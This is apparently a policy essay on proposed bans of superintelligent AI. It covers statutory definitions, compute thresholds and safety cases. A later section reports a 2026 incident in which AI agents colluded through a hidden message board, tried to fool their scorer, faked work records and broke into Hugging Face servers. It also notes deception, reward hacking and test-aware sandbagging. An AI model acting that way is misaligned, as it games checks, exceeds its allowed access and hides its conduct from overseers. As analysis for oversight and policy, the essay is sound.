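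Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal procedure. By this test, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is less extraordinary than it looks. It would restrict developers before any harm has occurred, but a developer whose model escapes is directly responsible, unlike the maker of a misused tool, and Congress would have to pass the Act through normal procedure. The administration's 2026 restrictions on frontier models, which came with few rules, are a better example of bypassing procedure.

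Most of what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend is worth doing whoever is right about superintelligence, though resilience helps only if people survive the first disaster. Better-defended computers, for example, would be harder for an escaped AI agent to seize. Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has been slow to fund such work.

### Testing the claim that superintelligence distracts people

The complaint about distraction predates the current bills. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), an interview study, one scholar said that stories about AGI are easy to tell but that this does not make AGI the greatest risk. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) disputes that editorial and notes that the subject had by then reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. None of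 these works measured whether anyone had been distracted.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each in one experiment. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

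Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If the distraction claim is right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Statistically significant after correction for many tests? |
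|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven differences points towards distraction, and it did not reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement with a larger American sample. The extinction stories did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. But every group thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate should not be "either-or".

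These results count heavily against the claim that extinction stories make the public care less about present harms. However, they do not show the effect of months of such stories, and participants gave opinions without having to choose how to spend money or time. Legislators could also be distracted even if voters are not, because they have limited time for hearings. Evidence on that point is thin, and sceptics describe policymakers in opposite ways. Tech Policy Press complained in March 2025 that policymakers were acting as if AGI were imminent. Four months later, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) reported that they tended to dismiss existential risk as overblown.

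Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily connect extinction with their own lives. They report that, in tests of campaign messages, concern rose more when the messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. The paper is a preprint by people who work for organisations that campaign or advise campaigners, so its findings need independent confirmation. They are consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate harms worry people more. If both are right, supporters of a ban have a reason to talk about present harms too, and preventing extinction and addressing present harms may conflict less than the *Nature* editorial suggested.

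### Whether the idea serves the companies

Critics also say that superintelligence is good marketing. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI companies' pitch to investors centers on the supposedly transformative effects of their technology. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025) quotes Altman as writing that "the takeoff has started" and that with abundant intelligence and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. A company that persuades legislators of such claims can also present itself as too important to restrain.

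The critics are right that AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, as Safe Superintelligence's valuation shows. But that incentive does not make the companies' claims false. MIRI, which sells no AI models, makes stronger claims about danger than any company does. Financial interests can also favor playing down the risk. Brookings, which discloses that Meta is one of its donors, published an article that plays down the risk's urgency. That is no reason to reject the article, and legislators should apply the same standard to the claims of Altman and Amodei by asking for evidence that outsiders can check.

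### A real risk, but not yet pressing

A July 2025 Brookings article takes a position between the sceptics and the campaigners. It accepts most of the risk argument, including the danger that a system would try to avoid shutdown. It calls AI a tool with no purposes of its own, but points out that tools already do things their makers did not want. Developers trained one program to collect points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to win races, but it went round in circles collecting points instead. When researchers asked GPT-4 to get past a test that websites use to block bots, it tricked a worker into helping by pretending to be a person with poor eyesight.

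Brookings nonetheless advised policymakers to spend most of their time on more urgent problems, because dangerous systems seemed remote. Later events have counted against the forecast behind this advice. The article said that industry had seen training on ever larger scales "hit a wall", and that language models no longer showed the rapid gains of 2022 and 2023. But Narayanan, who does not want to exaggerate progress, found a dramatic rise in capability over the two years to mid-2026. Larger training runs alone may well have brought diminishing returns, as Brookings said, but companies found other ways to improve their models.

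Brookings also saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That is no longer true. Narayanan's keynote describes testing agents on a problem that researchers have already solved but not yet published, and having those researchers judge the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports such a test on two problems. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers rejected both results. Agents can now do much of a technician's work, although on this small sample they still lack a good researcher's judgement.

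Other sceptical claims have held up better. Brookings observed that recent gains were concentrated in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, and Narayanan still finds AI much better at tasks of that kind. In 2026 Derek Thompson still described American economic growth as average and unemployment as below 5%, as the normal-technology view predicts. Those figures would also be expected shortly before a sudden change, so they do not rule one out. Narayanan and Kapoor warned in 2025 against adopting their view just because one new model, GPT-5, had disappointed people, and the same caution applies to abandoning it after a year of strong progress.

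In the survey that sceptics cite most often, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 researchers whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Tech Policy Press presents this as evidence that AGI is not imminent, but the question was only about current approaches, so someone who expected a better method next year could have given the same answer.

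Narayanan now says his framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's effects unlike those of earlier technologies. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would soon put everyone out of work. Legislators cannot use the framework to judge how likely such a discontinuity is, because its lessons come from technologies, such as electricity, that could not do the research needed to develop their own successors.

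## Whether a statute can define superintelligence

Congress could legislate about superintelligence even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the concept is incoherent. American courts regularly decide whether someone drove recklessly or acted in good faith, though philosophers have settled neither idea. But a ban does need a definition that developers can apply before they build a system and courts can apply afterwards. Legislators have tried to write one by comparing AI with people, describing an outcome it could cause, listing dangerous abilities, or limiting training compute.

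### What a definition has to do

A criminal law in the United States must give fair notice of what it forbids. Courts can strike one down as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people have to guess what it means, or if it leaves prosecutors free to decide for themselves whom to charge. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a person's earlier crimes carried a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was.

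The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which carries prison terms of up to 20 years, has a similar weakness because it bans characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. A judge would have to guess which present abilities could lead to a machine nobody has built. TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi*, a Turkish news report on the bill, says Caleb Max, the head of a business-friendly AI association, called the penalties ill-defined and probably unconstitutional. He probably overstates the problem, because the Act lists six such characteristics to guide judges, and courts tolerate looser wording when prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind, as they would here.

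If the statute defined superintelligence vaguely, courts would not have to accept the new department's interpretation, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Congress would have to give the department express power to fill in the details.

Officials must also be able to apply a definition before a system becomes superintelligent. A drug regulator can test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers and withdraw it if they fall ill. If a superintelligence would prevail over people, as supporters of a ban believe, officials could not withdraw it, so the definition must rest on something they can measure while a system is still too weak to resist them.

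The definition of the forbidden act matters too. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", according to the text on Congress.wiki. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an OpenAI test, before any release, so a rule about deployment would not have applied to them under that definition. The Sanders and Casar bill avoids this problem by counting internal use as deployment.

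### Better than people at most things

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their main definition within three weeks. Their one-page summary of 3 September 2026, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Their press release of 23 September, which Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times also uses "exceeds". *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases the bill itself as covering a system that beats people in most domains or tasks.

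The first wording, which included "match", would have extended the permanent ban to AGI, which several companies say they are trying to build. Prosecutors could have used a company's announcement that it had succeeded as evidence against it. Under the second wording, a system that only matches people falls outside this part of the ban, though the pause and the licensing rules could still apply to it.

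Some campaigners would prefer the wider version. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues for stopping short of AGI as well as superintelligence, and a law with that aim needs the word "match". The change matters less for the Act as a whole, because a system as capable as people could presumably automate AI research, which is one of the six banned characteristics. It would matter a great deal if Congress passed the definition without the list of banned characteristics.

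Both versions set a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who write about AI and national security, reserve the word for AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". A system slightly better than people in six fields out of ten would meet the sponsors' definition but not this one. The sponsors have a good reason to set the bar low, since a law that applied only once AI had a vast lead would come too late. But they could have made it clearer that their ban covers systems well short of superintelligence.

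A definition that compares AI with people can't be applied until someone chooses which people. A model might be better at chemistry than the average adult but worse than a professor and much worse than a university department. "Human cognitive performance" could refer to any of these, so developers who could face prison would not know which standard applies.

Somebody also has to choose and count the domains. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes one serious attempt, which adapts human psychological tests to score AI systems in ten areas of cognition. A total score of 100% represents a well-educated adult. By this measure, current models are "jagged", meaning very strong in some areas and weak in others.

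If a regulator used these ten areas and took "most" to mean at least six, a model that narrowly beat people in six areas would be illegal even if it could remember nothing from one day to the next. A model far beyond any person in five areas, including those most useful for hacking and persuasion, would be legal if it fell just short in the other five. The regulator could reverse either result by splitting one area into two. An average score would avoid the counting problem, but a few very high scores could offset serious weaknesses. A scale that stops at the level of an educated adult also cannot measure how far beyond that level a system has gone.

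Developers or outside evaluators would do the measuring, which would be possible only once a model existed. As Kolt notes, current agents can often tell when they are being tested. A low score might therefore show only that a system had reason to do badly.

### Able to overthrow a government

The Act's other main definition covers AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". The wording in the early summary was "overthrowing or undermining". The sponsors were right to drop "undermining" from their description, because a prosecutor could argue that a chatbot undermines the government whenever it spreads rumours about an election.

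According to TRT Haber, ControlAI, Miotti's organisation, praised this definition for targeting the development that risks human extinction without making legislators predict how such an AI would work. This is an advantage because a system able to overthrow a government would be worth banning whatever its design, and a list of technical features written in 2020 would have missed most of what makes today's models dangerous.

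Some lawyers who want a ban on superintelligence object to defining it by an outcome, such as overthrowing the government. After that outcome, no prosecutor would be left to bring the case. Before it, the prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a system could do something no system has ever done, and nobody can run the experiment. Officials could have the system attack a simulated government, but a defence lawyer would object that defeating simulated generals doesn't prove it could defeat real ones. Because experts disagree so widely about the risk, the defence could also easily find a credible witness.

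The recklessness requirement makes this worse. A developer who sincerely believes that its system could never threaten the government is not consciously ignoring the risk, so it has a good defence. Developers who worry about the danger and write their worries down would therefore face more legal risk than those who never considered it.

Supporters can reply that laws often use a stand-in for the harm they are meant to prevent. In most American states, a driver commits an offence with a blood alcohol level of 0.08%. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver would have crashed or was driving badly. A police officer can measure the level at the roadside before anyone gets hurt, and drivers know the limit in advance. But the law also punishes some people who would have got home safely. A statute on superintelligence could use dangerous abilities or training compute in the same way,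 if legislators accept that it will also stop some harmless systems.

Outcome-based definitions have a use outside the criminal courts. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model for up to 45 days because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which is also a judgement about what a system might do. A mistaken suspension does less harm than a mistaken conviction, which could send an engineer to prison for 20 years. The company loses some weeks of sales, and the secretary can lift the suspension.

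### Lists of dangerous abilities

The Sanders and Casar bill already uses stand-ins for superintelligence. Its "superintelligence precursor characteristics" include the capacity to hack, automate AI research, "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). An adviser who helped draft the bill told reporters that the aim was to prevent recursive self-improvement. The British bill takes a similar approach. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* calls it the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill and reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on ControlAI's behalf. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* explains that the bill would prohibit superintelligence and "monitor and restrict" its precursors, which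 would allow precursors to be treated less severely than superintelligence itself.

Evaluators can test for a listed ability during training and before release without a theory of intelligence. For example, they can ask a model to break into a computer and see whether it succeeds. But they cannot test a model before training starts, so a developer might commit an offence before discovering that its model has a banned ability. A sensible law would give developers a short period to report the ability and remove it without penalty.

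The lists also rarely specify how much of a capability a system must have. "Uplift" means that a model helps someone do better than they could without it, but a chemistry textbook does that too. A court would need to know whether to compare the model's user with someone who has a search engine, a library or nothing. Deception is even broader, because a system that bluffs at poker or writes a convincing part for a liar in a play can deceive humans.

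Regulators could make the definition precise by specifying a test and a pass mark. For AI research, they might choose 100 projects that would each take a skilled researcher a week, and count a model as able to automate research if it completes half of them without help. The pass mark would be arbitrary, as is the 0.08% blood alcohol limit for driving, but developers would know roughly where the line was. Officials could keep the actual projects secret, as examiners do, so that nobody could train a model to fail them.

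Even a precise list will miss dangers that its drafters did not foresee. Congress has the same problem with drugs, which it bans by listing them, so it lets the attorney general temporarily add a dangerous new drug without waiting for legislation. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991, even though people can go to prison for selling a drug that an official added to the list. The Department of Artificial Intelligence could have a similar power to add abilities to the statute's list.

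### Training compute

The only one of these measures that a developer knows before it starts work is training compute. For a typical language model, it depends on the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside the model, and the number of tokens, which are the words and parts of words in its training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

At about six operations per parameter for each token, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or just over 10²⁵. Inspectors can check a reported total against a data centre's records. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would need about a month. A model also cannot lower this total by doing badly on purpose, as it could lower its score on a test of ability.

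Legislators have chosen quite different thresholds and attached very different consequences to them.

| Law or proposal | Operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Members forbid the training run |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Development stops until the new department has set its rules |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | Officials presume that the model poses "systemic risk" and needs extra safeguards; the developer can contest this |
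| California's 2025 frontier AI law | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes safety information and reports serious incidents |
| Frontier Act | 10²⁶ | The developer publishes reports and reports serious incidents; larger developers also face audits |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | The developer submits the system for federal evaluation |

Stan reports that after the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill ends, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department. A threshold that is too low does much more damage in a law like this than in the European one, where a wrongly included developer can argue its case and continue its work.

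Compute is a poor measure of danger, however. It shows how much work went into a model and not what the model can do, so it would treat a giant weather model like a system designed for hacking unless the law was limited to general-purpose AI. It also becomes less accurate every year. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a developer in late 2026 could produce a model as capable as GPT-4 with about a 47th of the original compute. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by the estimate of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development:

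2 × 10²⁵ ÷ 47 ≈ 4 × 10²³

The Act's pause would apply to the old model but not to a new one that could do the same things. Even MIRI's much stricter limit would not cover the new one.

Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or run a finished model for longer on each question. A definition could count the large model's compute towards the small one's total, but that would not cover the extra compute used to answer questions after training ends. Thousands of copies of a legal model working together could also be more dangerous than one illegal model.

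Somebody therefore has to adjust the threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the energy secretary propose another definition of advanced AI, but only Congress could approve it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. This would stop an official from quietly expanding the law or severely weakening it. If Congress took two years to vote, though, the cost of training a model could fall to a ninth over that time. Letting officials lower the threshold at once, subject to a later vote, would be safer.

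### A spam filter, GPT-4 and a model from late 2026

Three real examples of software show how differently these definitions work: a simple spam filter, which learns which words appear in junk mail; GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023; and a leading general-purpose model of late 2026.

| Definition | Spam filter | GPT-4 | Late-2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | No | Arguably | Probably |
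| Exceeds people across most domains | No | No | Disputed |
| Could overthrow the government | No | No | Nobody can prove it either way |
| Has a listed ability | Only if a court read the list absurdly literally | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁵ operations | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10²⁶ operations | No | No | Very probably |

The spam filter sorts millions of messages better than people can, but that is one task. Counting the words in a million messages takes a filter well under a trillion (10¹²) operations. Only the list of abilities comes close to covering it, because many filters adjust themselves whenever a user marks a message as junk, and someone could call that modifying their own functions. No sensible court would convict the maker of an email program for this, but the drafters could remove the doubt by specifying changes that make a system generally more capable or harder to control.

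GPT-4 is a more awkward case. OpenAI reported that it passed a simulated bar exam and did well on school exams in subjects from biology to history, so a prosecutor could plausibly have argued that it matched people across a broad range of tasks. It did not exceed them in most domains, and it often failed at work that took a person more than a few minutes. But it showed one of the banned characteristics, deception, when it tricked a worker into helping it past a test for bots. A court that read the Act literally would have to find a three-year-old model permanently illegal on that ground. Its training compute is also twice the Act's threshold for the pause, so OpenAI could not fine-tune it.

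Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models. If training compute has grown 4.5-fold a year since GPT-4, the trend MacAskill and Moorhouse report, a leading model of late 2026 would have taken about 4 × 10²⁷ operations to train, 400 times the Act's threshold. Such a model can hack and do much of the work of AI research, so it would also fail the test of abilities. Whether it exceeds people in most domains depends on which people and which domains are chosen, and OpenAI's lawyers and the department's would presumably choose differently. The definition most closely connected to extinction, the ability to overthrow a government, gives no usable answer.

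The definitions that a regulator can apply therefore also cover GPT-4. This is a problem if the law permanently bans everything it covers and imprisons offenders, but less of one if it uses each measure for a suitable purpose. Congress could use compute to decide which developers must tell the government about a training run and give evaluators access. It could then use specific abilities, with published pass marks, to decide which systems a developer must stop building. Prison would be appropriate for someone who hid a test result or kept building a system after being ordered to stop, because everybody can understand those offences. The statute would not need to define superintelligence, though its statement of purpose could use the term to explain why the limits exist.

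### Executive Order 14434

The Trump administration has made the vocabulary harder to use. According to Common Dreams, the president told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake" and that American documents would use "super" instead, and he hoped the rest of the world's documents would do the same. A week later, on 29 September 2026, he signed Executive Order 14434, which makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for AI.

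The order changes the name but keeps the legal definition Congress wrote in 2020, which covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. A spam filter qualifies because it predicts which messages are junk. Under the order, it is Super Intelligence, although it can do only one thing. The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act use nearly the same term for a machine that could end human government.

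A president can choose the words his officials use but cannot rewrite a statute, so federal laws that refer to artificial intelligence keep their meaning. The order also does not oblige state legislatures, courts or newspapers to adopt the new term. News organisations have treated the term warily. IANS and the *Hindustan Times* both put it in quotation marks in their headlines about the White House accord.

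The confusion could still have practical effects. The Act would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, while the government's own documents would use "Super Intelligence" for technology it wants to promote. Foreign negotiators would have to ask which was meant. Pollsters would have to explain the word before asking voters whether to ban superintelligence, and a company accused of building it could answer that the government calls all AI by that name.

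The order also gives officials 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new definition. Changing the one Congress wrote would need legislation. A definition that covered only the most capable systems would bring federal usage closer to everyone else's. But if Congress put it into existing law, rules that now apply to all AI might stop applying to simpler programs, such as those that agencies use to screen applications for benefits.

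## Whether people can keep control

Even under a law with workable limits, somebody must judge whether the systems it allows are safe. Supporters of prohibition say that nobody can show in advance that people will control a superintelligence, because the first real test would come when it was already too strong to stop. Developers reply that control can improve along with capability. They study each generation of models, fix what goes wrong and apply the lessons to the next, which is why Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help so much. Until 2026 both sides argued mostly from theory. Now there are several cases of AI agents temporarily escaping their makers' control, and some early evidence of how well developers can fix the faults.

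### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented case because OpenAI let outsiders examine it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI, taking no payment, and describe what they found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety.

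On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a code to prove it. The instructions ruled out every other route. But the test's creators estimate that nobody can break into 30 to 40% of the programs through the intended flaw, so many agents had an impossible task.

Some of the agents looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared storage system. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined this improvised message board, and they soon worked out how to produce the codes without doing the task. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw.

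The agents set out to fool the scorer. About ten hours after the board started, a new agent began assigning work to hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn how the system would respond. As part of this project, the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for earlier test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details on the open internet, and by the next afternoon the group was running its own programs on Hugging Face's servers. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in.

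The first accounts were more comforting. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. It also quoted a Hugging Face employee who had concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The employee's remark fits the later evidence, since the agents apparently wanted information and had nothing against Hugging Face. But Wijk and colleagues contradict the claim that the AI did not know it was hacking. They found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because they thought it would help the group.

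At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work. About 7% faked parts of those records, though only in small trials that were easy to spot. In the agents' written reasoning, the target was always the automated scorer, never OpenAI's staff.

OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Its August technical report says its agents had used the same storage system to communicate in May and later broken into it, which led to an outage in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

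### Goals, containment and instructions

The attack happened partly because the agents had the wrong goals, partly because OpenAI contained them badly, and partly because it gave them careless instructions. Removing any one of these causes would probably have prevented it.

If OpenAI had removed the impossible tasks, most of the agents would have had no reason to look for the board. The instructions were worded clearly enough, but OpenAI was careless in choosing the tasks. If the storage system had been secure, the agents would still have searched for a way out, but they would have failed. An agent aligned with OpenAI's purpose for the test would have reported that its task was impossible and stopped. OpenAI accepts that its models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

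Nobody has yet publicly explained where the bad goals came from. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have treated messages from other agents as legitimate orders. If so, the fault is narrower than a general willingness to break rules, and probably easier to fix.

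A regulator can check whether a test environment has holes and whether its tasks are possible, much as a factory inspector checks the guards on machines, but a system's goals are far harder to inspect. Containment, however, is the protection that a more capable system is best able to defeat, so a law that dealt only with containment would help least against superintelligence.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. Its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. Calling the tests misconfigured fairly blames containment, but an aligned model should have stopped if it realised it had left the test.

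Companies noticed these incidents after the fact, so the incidents do not show how common such behaviour is. METR had documented 44 cases of agents that defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That number is worrying, but it cannot be turned into a rate because the total number of uses is unknown. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in 10 of them, or about 8%. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could easily be anywhere between 4% and 14%.

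Even a reliable rate would be hard to interpret, because a test that gives a model few opportunities to misbehave will make it look safer than it is. Nearly all the agents active on the message board during the attack took part in it. The episode still looks like the work of a few unusual agents, because only a small minority of those OpenAI launched in July ever used the board. Most of the others may have behaved well only because they had a task they could do or never found the board.

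### Whether developers are getting better at it

Developers argue that they can find and reduce faults like these. In August Anthropic reported a study in which AI systems, working as automated researchers, mitigated ten alignment failures. This is encouraging because if AI can do alignment research, safety work could speed up when the rest of AI research does. But the result comes from the company itself, and someone has to notice a failure before a human or automated researcher can work on it.

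The case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI decided in September not to release, offers evidence for both sides. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had and had not done, and it continued tasks without asking permission. The tests detected this and the company acted on the results, as the step-by-step approach requires. But the decline also shows that developers cannot assume alignment will improve with each generation.

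OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring during training. OpenAI now keeps frontier training off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of containment. A model has to pass a safety review before employees can use it for practical work, and another before the public can use it.

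OpenAI's monitoring has also become much stricter. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), automated investigators have examined suspicious behaviour by the most capable models since the summer. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert suggests a serious breach, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

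An hour would have been plenty in July, when nearly three days passed between the first message on the board and the takeover of Hugging Face's servers. It would be much less useful against the kind of system MIRI describes, whose scientists think ten thousand times faster than people and could do about 14 months of thinking in that hour.

### From these agents to a superintelligence

The July attack makes several parts of the risk argument more believable. The agents understood the rules and broke them for the sake of a score. They also tried to gain access to other computers and control over their own records, because both would help with a goal that had nothing to do with power. Their behaviour is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence occurring outside thought experiments.

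But the agents showed no sign of a lasting aim beyond the test, such as surviving it or acquiring power for later. They also wrote down their plans in words people could read and made no attempt to disguise their reasoning, which is largely why investigators could reconstruct the attack. Nobody knows whether a far more capable system would do the same. OpenAI treats this as an open problem and now tests how "monitorable" its models are, meaning how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

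The incidents also provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would prevail over people. Once people understood what was happening in July, they could still stop it, which is reassuring about the agents of 2026. But supporters of prohibition never claimed that today's agents were unstoppable.

The investigation may be the least reassuring part of the episode. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and a message board with more than a million entries. They could not read it all, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, so people were already relying on a model under investigation to tell them what had happened. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time,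 and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that it had lied to them, but they could not rule it out. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

### What it would take to prove control

Suppose a regulator asked a developer to prove that it could control its next model. The obvious method is to run a large number of tests and count the failures. If there are none in *n* independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a single failure:

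3 ÷ 3,000,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

A large company could perhaps afford that. But the calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way after the tests as during them. A model that recognised the tests and behaved well because of them could pass all three million and still behave differently afterwards.

Aviation has a better method. Regulators want any failure that could destroy an airliner to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can fly a prototype for a billion hours, so engineers work out how often each part fails and build in backups. OpenAI's approach to AI is similar, with four layers of protection, so that if one fails another should limit the damage. If each layer failed one time in 100, and the failures had nothing to do with one another, all four would fail together only once in 100 million times:

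(1/100)⁴ = 1/100,000,000

In an aircraft, it is often fair to assume that a hydraulic pump and its backup will fail independently. That assumption may not hold for the safeguards around a misaligned AI system, because the system might look for ways to disable them all. In July, agents were working on ways to escape their containers and to falsify their records at the same time. If a system that could defeat the first layer could also defeat all the others, the true figure would be one in 100, the same as with a single layer.

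Neither calculation shows that control is impossible. Researchers might learn to read a model's goals from its internal workings instead of inferring them from its behaviour. But supporters of prohibition are right that no developer can offer such proof today.

### Safety cases and who judges them

The law usually lets people build what they like unless the government can show that it is dangerous. For medicines, nuclear power stations and airliners, however, the company has to show that its product is safe enough. In many such industries it does this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In a good safety case, the company sets out what could go wrong, what prevents it and what evidence supports each step, so that a critic can find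 the weakest step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to frontier AI, arguing that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

Two years later OpenAI, a leading developer, agreed. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each generation of models brings new abilities, which make it hard to complete a safety argument as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

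OpenAI's training safety guidelines require a safety case that covers alignment, containment and monitoring, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of them. A colleague from outside the training team then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If someone discovers a new problem that might undermine the safety case, OpenAI must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

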